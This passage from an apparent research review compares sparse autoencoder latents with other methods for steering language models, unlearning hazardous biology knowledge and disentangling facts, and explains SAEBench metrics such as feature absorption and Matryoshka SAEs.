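Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because they sampled different requests or because scores from a language-model judge are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and combined its ratings differently. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings and then averages over answers, whereas Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over the answers first and then took the harmonic mean. If one answer gets 0 for the concept and 2 for the other ratings, and a second gets 0 for following the instruction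 and 2 for the others, both answers score 0 under AxBench's method. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging first can only raise a score or leave it the same, so the comparison with AxBench's figures for ReFT-r1 and prompting favours the SAE.

The filter also changes which concepts are counted, because removing a latent removes its paired concept from the average. ReFT-r1 and prompting were tested on all 500 concepts. Arad and colleagues therefore showed that they can predict which latents will steer well, which is useful to someone browsing a dictionary, but not that the dictionary has a good steering latent for each concept a user might want.

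### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether more interpretable SAEs are also more useful for steering, which matters if people choose SAEs for their clear descriptions. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs at six levels of sparsity on each of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B). They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated interpretation score, and steering with AxBench's method on 100 latents from each SAE.

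They then compared the SAEs in pairs using Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which is 1 if the more interpretable SAE always steers better, −1 if it always steers worse, and 0 if there is no relationship. They found τ = 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (τ = 0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and absent or slightly negative among the least sparse.

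Wang and colleagues next selected latents by their effect on the model's predictions. Their measure, Δ Token Confidence, is simpler than the output score because it ignores which words a latent promotes. In the version they used, it is the change in the negative logarithm of the top token's probability when the latent is amplified:

$$\Delta C = -\log p_{max}^{amplified} + \log p_{max}^{normal}$$

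If the probability of the model's most likely next word falls from 0.5 to 0.05, ΔC is about 2.3. Latents with ΔC near zero barely affect the prediction, so the selection favours latents with large positive or negative values.

| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

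The scores in the first row may be no better than those of unsteered models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that three unsteered models scored about 0.16 on 50 AxBench concepts, presumably because ordinary answers sometimes happen to fit the concept. SAEs averaged 0.165 in AxBench itself. The two studies used different concepts, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that a latent picked by its description often does nothing useful.

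Wang and colleagues report that their measure improves on the output score by 52.52%, which is the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over unselected latents. Steering scores are about 30% higher on average with their measure than with the output score. These scores are somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues tried several groups of latents from each SAE and kept the group that steered best. But on Gemma 2 9B, the output score did better for two of the five SAE designs.

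After selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Choosing an SAE for its interpretability score therefore didn't reliably help when its latents were then selected by their effects. Because the study compares averages for whole SAEs, it can't show whether a clearly described latent steers better than a vaguely described one in the same SAE.

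Combining several latents is another possible remedy, but a ranking of latents is a poor guide to which ones to combine. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several selection methods and found that, with each of them, adding more top-ranked latents beyond a certain number had little effect or made steering worse.

### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

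In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They kept Gemma Scope's latents but replaced the automated descriptions with human-written labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They used eleven forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and SAEs with about 131,000 latents at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B.

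For each post, they compute the share of tokens on which a latent is active. If the share is above a threshold, they count the latent as predicting the tag. They then score every pairing of latent and tag by a calibrated F1:

$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

*TP*, *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a fixed reference share of 0.001. Ordinary F1 depends on how common a tag is, so scores for rare and common tags are hard to compare. The weight *w* adjusts the false positives as if every tag had a frequency of π₀.

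Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a latent picks out 60 of them plus 5 others. The ordinary F1 is 120/165, or 0.73. With π = 0.01, *w* is about 10, so the 5 mistakes count as about 50 and the calibrated F1 falls to 0.57. This heavy penalty on false positives favours higher thresholds, which tend to select posts in which the topic dominates. That suits the data, because users often don't tag topics they mention only briefly.

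A pair of a tag and a latent goes on to the steering test only if the tag appears on at least 50 posts, the latent's output score is at least 0.001, and the pair is among the 50 best from its forum that meet both conditions.

For each pair, Jørgensen and Hansen generated answers to 20 requests at 20 strengths. They repeatedly chose the best strength on 15 of the requests and scored it on the other five. AxBench had also chosen a strength for each concept, using five requests. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore differ from AxBench in having more data for the choice, although they present tuning the strength for each latent as the departure.

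With these labels, SAE steering on several forums scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA (0.602 at layer 20 and 0.580 at layer 31), but still below prompting. A control test of 100 random latents with their usual descriptions scored about as badly as in AxBench, so the new test procedure doesn't explain the improvement.

In one example of successful steering, the model answered with a latent labelled "alcohol" turned up. It correctly translated "good evening" into French as "Bonsoir" and then warned the user to drink responsibly. The answer scored 1.5 out of 2.

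The judge may recognise simple tags more easily than long automated descriptions, and this would raise any method's scores. Prompting did improve with the new labels. But when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at how well the answers included the concept, steering nearly matched prompting with the new labels, whereas it was far behind with the usual descriptions. In another check, they used the original descriptions for both random latents and the latents their procedure had picked. The picked latents still steered better, so part of the gain comes from the choice of latents rather than the wording of the labels.

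The output score contributed only modestly to these results. This is surprising because without it the procedure chooses latents entirely by what activates them, much as SAE-A did in AxBench. One difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the strongest matches, while SAE-A had to find a latent for every concept on a fixed list. Sparsity also had little effect.

In some cases, the judge also seems to have been too strict. A latent labelled "cavalry" led the model to replace a chicken with a horse, and one labelled "spain" led it to write a code comment in Spanish, but both answers scored zero for the concept. A small trial with Danish students found no clear evidence that the judge favours one steering method over another.

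### How far the comparison with LoRA goes

Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. They compared their scores with LoRA's published scores on AxBench's concepts, which were drawn from descriptions of latents and were often more awkward than the tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, so LoRA might have too. The two sets of scores also came from different layers.

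Keeping the 50 best pairs matters even more. LoRA, like DiffMean, can learn any concept that someone has examples of, and its average on AxBench includes the concepts it handled badly. The SAE's average covers only topics that had a good match in the dictionary. That average shows that some latents steer well, so poor directions can't fully explain AxBench's result. It is much weaker evidence of how an SAE would do on a concept that a user chose in advance.

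The method also needs at least 50 labelled posts for each tag, so like SAE-A it loses the convenience of working without labels, although one labelled set can identify many latents at once. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their settings on seven forums at layer 32. Results were broadly similar on the four other forums and at layer 17, which are a fairer test. Their method did not transfer to Llama 3.1 8B, which they could not steer well with a public set of SAEs.

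They do not recommend SAE steering for products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model, but consider it useful in research, where it can confirm that a latent has the effect its label suggests.

### Stronger rivals

AxBench's LoRA is also no longer a strong baseline. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.914 for a LoRA on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.641 for AxBench's LoRA at layer 20 of the same model.

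Newer single steering vectors, such as RePS, also do better than AxBench's. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) train RePS on pairs of answers to the same request, one that includes the concept and one that doesn't. Training makes the first answer more likely relative to the second when the vector is added, and less likely when the activation's component along the vector is removed. RePS scored 0.892 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. A vector trained only to reproduce the example answers reached 0.788, well above ReFT-r1's 0.630, so preference training accounts for only part of the progress. Wu, Yu and colleagues also varied the steering strength during training and searched widely for good training settings.

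RePS still scored below prompting on larger models, with 1.269 against 1.547 on Gemma 3 27B. It beat prompting in a test that AxBench had not included, where the model had to avoid a certain behaviour while users told it to ignore that instruction. On the same 27B model, RePS scored 0.734 and the best prompt 0.275. Users could override the prompt more easily on larger models, because those models also followed users' instructions better. The test did not include SAEs, so it shows that editing activations can have an advantage over prompting, but not that SAE latents have the same advantage.

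*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) competes more directly with the convenience of an SAE, because a user can type a description of a concept and get a steering vector without collecting examples or searching a dictionary. The network that produces the vectors was trained on AxBench's 16,000 concepts. It also reads the model's activations on the user's request, so each request gets its own vector. On concepts it had not seen in training, it scored 0.934 on Gemma 2 9B, while prompting scored 1.091 on the same concepts. Training the network takes far more computation than training a single vector.

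A-PSR, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), has the highest score in the table below. It trains edits at every layer to imitate a prompt's effect on the model's activations, and adjusts their strength from token to token. All scores are for Gemma 2 9B, and single-layer edits are at layer 20.

| Method | Steering score | Examples needed for a new concept? |
|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.120 | Yes |
| HyperSteer, concepts seen in training | 1.091 | – |
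| Prompting | 1.075 | No |
| HyperSteer, new concepts | 0.934 | No |
| RePS, single vector | 0.892 | Yes |
| LoRA, AxBench's version | 0.602 | Yes |
| SAE, filtered by output score | 0.546 | No |
| SAE, AxBench's version | 0.191 | No |

The filtered SAE scores about half as high as the leading methods, even with the more generous scoring and the smaller set of concepts. Better selection has closed part of the gap between SAEs and other methods in AxBench, but a direction that an SAE learned for reconstructing activations still usually steers less effectively than one trained to change the output.

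Sparse features may still help when a method optimises them for the task. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) adjusts them by gradient ascent to match one of six levels of thinking, such as understanding or evaluating. On AxBench's scale, it scored best at five of the six levels, sometimes narrowly. For "understand" it scored 0.950, against 0.907 for a dense version of the optimisation, and for "evaluate" it scored 1.399 against 1.389.

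A method can also score well on AxBench while damaging abilities that the benchmark doesn't check. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including SAE latents, A-PSR and HyperSteer, and also measured their effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No method that edits activations expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects. Methods with trained edits generally offered a better trade-off than methods without them, and Yang and colleagues place SAE latents in the second group.

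## Removing and editing specific knowledge

Steering usually adds a topic to a model's output. Removing or changing one piece of knowledge while leaving the rest intact is harder, because editing a latent that mixes the target with something else affects both. If SAEs separate a model's concepts, they should be good at this. But in the first tests, they did worse than fine-tuning and supervised directions, and usually no better than single neurons. More recent latent-based methods have beaten fine-tuning, mostly by using the latents to decide when to intervene.

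### Clamping latents for hazardous biology

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (October 2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from two small chat models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions in WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Guessing gets a quarter of these right, so for each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for Gemma 2B and 522 for Gemma 2 2B.

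To measure side effects, they tested the model's accuracy on questions about history, geography, computer science and human ageing from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. They also measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary web text.

The researchers discarded latents that were active too often on Wikipedia text, then chose the remaining ones that were most often active on hazardous biology papers. Whenever a chosen latent was active, they clamped it to a fixed negative value.

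Clamping latents to zero had no effect. In one case, a latent for natural selection and adaptation was active on a question about bats. With the latent clamped to zero, Gemma 2B still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. With it clamped to about −20, the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 99%. Clamping to zero already removes a latent's whole contribution, so clamping to −20 did much more than remove the latent.

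The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a few layers of the model. It pushes activations on hazardous text in a fixed random direction and keeps those on Wikipedia text close to their original values. On Gemma 2 2B, clamping 10 to 50 latents could remove about as much hazardous knowledge as RMU. Clamping lowered MMLU accuracy more than RMU did, but it harmed the prediction of web text less.

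Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) later reran the comparison in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, allowing each method to reduce MMLU accuracy by at most 1%. Gemma 2 2B still answered 59% of the hazardous questions correctly with clamped latents, compared with 50% after RMU.

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the latents' own directions mattered. They kept the chosen latents as triggers but pushed the activation along the directions of random latents. This removed much less knowledge on Gemma 2 2B but worked just as well on Gemma 2B, where the latents may therefore have served only as detectors. The test questions were also imperfect, since Gemma 2B got 39 of its 172 right in every order of the answer options when it saw only the options and not the question.

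Farrell and colleagues suggested trying wider SAEs. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (Hatua, Cano and Subudhi, 2026) tested them on facts about invented authors. The study divided the increase in the model's loss on the targeted author by the increase on other authors, so a higher ratio means a more selective edit. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 64,000 latents, the ratio rose from 1.1 to 5.5 on GPT-2 Large and from 3.1 to 6.1 on Llama 3.2 1B, but fell slightly on GPT-2 Small, from 2.3 to 2.0. The study compared SAEs only with one another, so it can't show whether wider ones would match fine-tuning.

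### A city's country and its continent

Hazardous biology is hard to separate exactly from ordinary biology. The RAVEL benchmark uses facts that are easier to separate, such as a city's country and its continent. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) used RAVEL to test whether researchers can use SAE latents to change one of these facts without changing the other.

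Suppose the model reads a prompt about Tokyo, and the researcher records its activation at the city's name. The model then reads a prompt about Paris, and the researcher replaces part of the activation there with the values from Tokyo. If the method has found the right parts, the model should answer as follows:

| Part copied from Tokyo | Country of Paris | Continent of Paris |
|---|---|---|
| None | France | Europe |
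| Country | Japan | Europe |
| Continent | France | Asia |

The score is the average of two accuracies, one for the fact that should change and one for the fact that should stay the same.

Chaudhary and Geiger used 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small could name. They compared four public SAEs with neurons, meaning the individual dimensions of the activation. In each case, they trained a mask to choose which latents or neurons to copy. They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that learns new directions in activation space for this task. DAS was meant to show how high a score was possible.

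These are the scores, out of 100, for changing the country and keeping the continent:

| What the researchers copied | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 94 |
| Neurons | 71 | 73 |
| Latents, OpenAI's SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Latents, Joseph Bloom's SAE | 43 | 64 |
| Latents, Apollo Research's two SAEs | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 |

An edit that changed nothing would score at least 50, because the continent would always stay the same. Three of the four SAEs scored below 50 at one layer or the other. Reconstruction errors may have caused some of the damage. For example, replacing the layer 1 activation with its reconstruction from Bloom's SAE, before any edit, left the model with only 56% of its knowledge of the cities.

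The DAS scores show that GPT-2 small represents the two facts in largely separate directions. An SAE could in principle have found those directions, but OpenAI's SAE performed only as well as the neurons.

### Dictionaries built with knowledge of the task

A few months earlier, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) had built a supervised dictionary from simple averages. The paper studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". It described each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

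For each value *v* of an attribute *a*, such as "the other name is Mary", the dictionary has one direction:

$$u_{a=v} = \text{mean}(x \mid a=v) - \text{mean}(x)$$

To change the value from *v* to *v′*, the researchers subtract the old direction and add the new one:

$$x' = x - u_{a=v} + u_{a=v'}$$

The overall mean cancels out, so the edit is the difference-in-means direction from the old value to the new one. In more than 80% of cases, these edits gave the same next word as replacing the activations with those from a sentence that had the new value.

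For each sentence in this test, an algorithm looked for the latents to remove and add that would bring the activation closest to its target. This did not require accurate descriptions of the latents, so poor descriptions can't explain the results here, though they accounted for much of the SAE's low detection score in AxBench.

With SAEs trained only on sentences of this type, editing up to six latents could change the order of the names, but could change the other name only slightly. SAEs trained on general web text often needed edits to 32 or more latents, which sometimes replaced almost the whole reconstruction. Makelov and colleagues had not tuned their SAEs exhaustively, so better ones might need fewer edits.

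Many latents had clear meanings for the task, but the SAEs also missed concepts the model was using. At one point in the network, the activation encoded both names, but the SAEs learned many latents for one name and few for the other, whose contribution to the activation was slightly smaller. When the researchers artificially shrank the larger contribution, more latents for the other name appeared. The SAEs probably favored the larger contribution because their training loss penalizes reconstruction error, which is greater when a larger component is left out. A concept's contribution to the reconstruction can differ from its importance to the model's answer.

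### MIB's ranking

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, extended the copying test to larger models and newer SAEs. Besides RAVEL's facts about cities, it used multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, school science questions, and two-digit addition. On the multiple-choice questions, for example, a method had to change the position of the right answer separately from its letter. On the addition problems, it had to change whether the model carried a one.

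The table gives the average percentage of edits that had the intended effect. The first three columns combine the published scores for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The last column covers only Llama, because no method did better than chance at addition on Gemma.

| What the researchers copied | City facts | Colour questions | Science questions | Carrying a one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 65.0 | 85.8 | 81.5 | 54 |
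| Neurons | 58.7 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 47 |
| SAE latents | 55.8 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 38 |
| PCA directions | 53.8 | 56.8 | 74.5 | 37 |
| The whole activation | 48.2 | 57.0 | 55.3 | 35 |

DAS came first, which is unsurprising because it learns its directions from examples of the edits it has to make. The comparison with neurons is fairer to SAEs because Mueller and colleagues trained the same kind of mask to select neurons and latents. Averaged over layers, neurons did better than latents in all 16 combinations of model and variable. When only each method's best layer was counted, latents led in three of the 16, by one point each.

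The benchmark is still open to new entries. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components substantially improved on these baselines.

### Intervening only on relevant text

Muhamed and colleagues argued that SAEs had done badly at unlearning because earlier researchers clamped the latents on every kind of text. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, first decides whether a text is about the unwanted subject:

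1. Choose latents that are much more active on the unwanted text than on ordinary text.
2. For each new prompt, calculate the share of tokens on which at least one of these latents is active.
3. If the share is higher than for 95% of ordinary texts, clamp all the chosen latents to a negative value on every token.
4. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

This reduced Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on the same 522 biology questions to 30%, close to guessing, while MMLU accuracy stayed above 99%. The baselines were RMU, Farrell and colleagues' method and four others that alter the model's weights. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also argues for conditional clamping.

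This result is consistent with the earlier one. Muhamed and colleagues used the same model and an SAE of the same size at the same layer, and when they reran the older method, it still performed worse than RMU. Their choice of latents helped somewhat, but without the check on each prompt, strong clamping again lowered MMLU accuracy.

The check is a form of detection, though, so a dense linear probe could do it too. None of the six baselines used one, so we can't tell from the comparison whether SAE latents were the best way to decide when to intervene. The MMLU questions also left out ordinary biology, so a guardrail that blocked all biology would have lost very little accuracy on them.

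A second, stricter test required the model to forget the Harry Potter books but keep what it had learned from a fan wiki about them. The guardrail reduced the model's knowledge of the books by 95% and increased its knowledge of the wiki by 5%, while RMU reduced knowledge of the books by only 4%. The guardrail was less effective at preventing word-for-word recitation of passages, which fell by 45%.

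Muhamed and colleagues also chose latents by searching the latents' descriptions for "Biology" or "Cybersecurity", with no training examples. This method also beat RMU, although they tried several thresholds and highlighted the best one. It is one of the few cases where descriptions alone were enough to find useful latents.

### Detecting instead of editing

*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear classifier on SAE latents to recognise the unwanted subject, instead of editing the latents. When the classifier detects the subject, the model answers "I don't know". Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell to 0% on both models tested, whereas the best of four fine-tuning baselines, one of which was RMU, left it at 25% or more. The SAE method lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points.

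These figures exaggerate how much knowledge the method blocked. The two models had scored only about 32% beforehand, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that answers "I don't know" scores zero even if it knows the answers. All four baselines change the model's weights, so the comparison again leaves out a classifier on raw activations. Li and colleagues prove that, if the intervention always works, how much unwanted knowledge gets through depends on how often the detector misses it, so a better detector is the obvious thing to test.

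The latents helped the researchers find a flaw in their detector. One latent that contributed to false alarms responded to confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the cybersecurity training examples. The detector had partly learned to detect this style of answering, the kind of spurious correlation that sparse probes were supposed to avoid.

*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) separates detecting from editing more directly, in image generators. It used the same SAEs in two ways to remove objects such as horses from generated pictures. The first was to suppress the latents, but strong suppression left visible distortions and weaker edits left the horse. The second worked better. It used the latents only to locate the horse, then replaced the activations there with others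 from the same picture. This method averaged 95.3% on an object-removal benchmark, 3.8% better than the previous best SAE-based method.

### Changing the weights

All these guardrails leave the knowledge in the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can switch the guardrail off. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) instead uses latents to guide fine-tuning, which trains the model to make selected latents less active on hazardous text while keeping its activations on harmless text close to the original. The paper also tests the model on ordinary biology, which the MMLU questions in the earlier tests omitted.

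| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, hazardous | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | Gemma 2 2B, hazardous | Gemma 2 2B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 68.3% | 76.8% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 29.7% | 54.5% |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 27.8% | 48.8% |
| ELM (another fine-tuning method) | 41.4% | 62.2% | 27.8% | 40.5% |

CRISP removed about as much hazardous biology knowledge as RMU and preserved more ordinary biology knowledge in both models. Its advantage was less consistent on cybersecurity. With Llama, RMU preserved slightly more ordinary computer science knowledge but removed less hazardous knowledge.

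This is better evidence for SAEs than the guardrails provide, because CRISP has to separate hazardous from harmless knowledge within one field, and the change stays in the weights. But CRISP targets a few directions in the activation, whereas RMU and ELM alter the whole activation, so the improvement may not depend on the SAE. Training against a few difference-in-means directions in the same way would test this.

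## SAEBench and the audit of its scores

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, whereas most of the tests so far compared them with other methods. It is meant to show which designs and settings produce better SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues released a first version on 10 December 2024 and published the finished benchmark at ICML in 2025. They found that SAEs with more accurate reconstructions often did no better on more practical measures, and that a new design, the Matryoshka SAE, did better on most of them. Chanin (2026) tested the benchmark itself in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advised researchers to stop using two of its eight measures, both of which had counted in favour of Matryoshka SAEs.

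### The eight measures

Karvonen and colleagues sort the measures into four groups. The reconstruction group has one, loss recovered. It compares the language model's error in predicting the next token under three conditions: with its activations intact ($H_{orig}$), with the SAE's reconstruction in their place ($H^*$), and with the activations set to zero ($H_0$):

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

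If a language model's loss is 2.5 with its original activations, 2.7 with the SAE's reconstructions in their place and 12.5 with the activations ablated, the SAE has recovered 98% of the loss. The interpretability group has one measure, the automated interpretation score, averaged over 1,000 latents.

SAEBench has two tests of concept detection, sparse probing and feature absorption. Sparse probing trains classifiers on a few latents for 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a person's profession or a programming language. The main results use a single latent.

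The last group measures whether an SAE keeps separate concepts in separate latents. It includes the biology unlearning test and the RAVEL test on facts about cities, both described in the previous section. Karvonen and colleagues added two measures of their own, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

### Feature absorption

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction *s* and the word "short" by a direction *t*. The activation for "short" is then *s* + *t*, and an SAE with one latent for each direction needs both latents to rebuild the activation. But if the "short" latent has the direction *s* + *t*, it can rebuild the activation alone, and the "starts with S" latent can stay inactive. The second arrangement uses fewer latents, so it has a lower sparsity penalty.

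The result is a latent that responds to words starting with S, except "short". Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent that is active on 95% of such words but inactive on an arbitrary 5%. A user could not detect these gaps from the examples that activate the latent most strongly.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily" because a separate latent represented that name instead.

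SAEBench measures absorption with first letters, since the right answers are known. For each letter, a linear probe on the raw activations finds the model's own direction for it. Sparse probing then finds the SAE's main latent for the letter, or several if the concept has split between them. Let *M* be the main latents' contribution along the probe's direction, and *A* the contribution of other latents. On words that the probe classifies correctly but the main latents don't fully account for,

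$$\text{absorption} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

If the "starts with S" latent contributes 0.5 on the word "short" and the "short" latent contributes 1.5, the absorption is 0.75. Other words count as zero, and the final score is the average over words. *A is for Absorption* (2024), which first described the problem, found more of it in wider or sparser SAEs.

### Removing one concept without another

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) adapts a debiasing method in which a person chooses the latents to delete. SCR automates the choice. One version uses short biographies labelled by profession and gender:

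1. Train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender.
2. Find the *n* latents that contribute most to a separate probe for gender.
3. Set those latents to zero, and test the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated.

The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this restores:

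$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{ablated} - A_{biased}}{A_{oracle} - A_{biased}}$$

$A_{oracle}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If the biased classifier gets 60% right, deleting the gender latents raises this to 74%, and the oracle gets 95%, the score is 14/35, or 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) doesn't need a biased dataset. It trains one probe for each of several classes, such as accountants, dentists and filmmakers, and deletes the latents most important to one class at a time. If $D_{ij}$ is the accuracy that the probe for class *j* loses when the latents for class *i* are deleted, then

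$$\text{TPP} = \text{mean}_i\, D_{ii} - \text{mean}_{i \neq j}\, D_{ij}$$

Suppose deleting the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 5 on average. The dentist class then contributes the difference, 0.20, to the score.

Both measures set latents to zero, which is a stricter test than clamping them to extreme values. Clamping a few latents to extreme values can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others, whereas setting latents to zero removes a concept only if the chosen latents contain all of it.

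Neither measure shows whether an SAE is a good tool for removing concepts. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced both measures in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* to track progress in SAEs, and say that they were not trying to improve on existing methods of concept removal.

### Where baselines won

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, but they do not list the winner for each task. Their clearest figure is for RAVEL on Gemma 2 2B, where a supervised method based on DAS scored 0.87. Chanin later measured about 0.70 for two Gemma Scope SAEs on the same test. The supervised method was meant as an upper bound, and it had more parameters and trained longer than the mask that selected the SAE's latents.

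For concept detection on Gemma 2 2B, Chanin's accuracy figures were 72% to 76% with one Gemma Scope latent and 85% to 87% with five. A dense probe, which uses all of the raw activations, reached 94%, but on a different model, Pythia-1B, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The 113-dataset study had already found that dense probes do better.

Two other measures use a classifier on raw activations as the reference. The absorption test treats a dense probe's answers as correct, and a score of 1 on SCR means matching the oracle classifier. For unlearning, RMU had outperformed the latent-clamping method that SAEBench uses. Karvonen and colleagues report no competing method for TPP.

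SAEs clearly beat a probe limited to single dimensions of the raw activations, which had an accuracy of only 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They also beat PCA directions at sparse probing, and the margin was larger with five latents than with one. In automated interpretation, Gemma Scope latents scored higher than neurons, PCA directions and raw dimensions.

The comparison with single dimensions shows that SAEs gather each concept into fewer units than the model's own dimensions do, which helps people who want to read those units. But single dimensions are a weak baseline for detection, as they were in Anthropic's biology test.

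### What the 200 SAEs showed

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, covering seven designs, three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and a wide range of sparsity. They trained all the SAEs on the same data in the same order, so differences in training data could not explain the results.

More accurate reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably predict better scores on other metrics. Among SAEs with an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction and Matryoshka came fifth of the seven designs. (BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary by token.) Yet Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing at commonly used sparsity levels. Their lead on sparse probing was small enough that Karvonen and colleagues elsewhere call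 Matryoshka only "near best" on that metric.

As dictionaries grew, reconstruction and automated interpretation generally improved, but absorption got worse and SCR scores fell for most designs. Most designs still did worse on SCR with larger dictionaries when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of deleted latents from 5 to 500, a check on whether scores fell because deleting 20 latents removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary. Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents showed the same pattern.

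Karvonen and colleagues suspect that large dictionaries split general concepts into narrow ones. Bussmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts, and the rest represent concepts from the smaller dictionary more sparsely.

No level of sparsity was best on every metric. Sparser SAEs were often easier to interpret, while less sparse ones had less absorption and did better on RAVEL and TPP. An L0 between 50 and 150 was a reasonable compromise.

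In the December 2024 version of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs, but they had the most after Karvonen and colleagues improved their training. The researchers think the earlier ReLU SAEs had looked good because many of their latents were never active. A comparison between designs can therefore depend on how well each one was trained.

### How a Matryoshka SAE works

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once. For example, the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 8,192, and then all 32,768. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of these sizes, the main part of the loss is

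$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b_{dec} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

This makes absorption costly. Let *s* be (1, 0) and *t* be (0, 1), so that the activation for "short" is (1, 1). Suppose the SAE has only two latents, with nested dictionaries of one and two latents:

| Arrangement | Error with the first latent only | Error with both latents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
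| Absorption: the "starts with S" latent is inactive and the "short" latent has direction (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Separate latents: both are active, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

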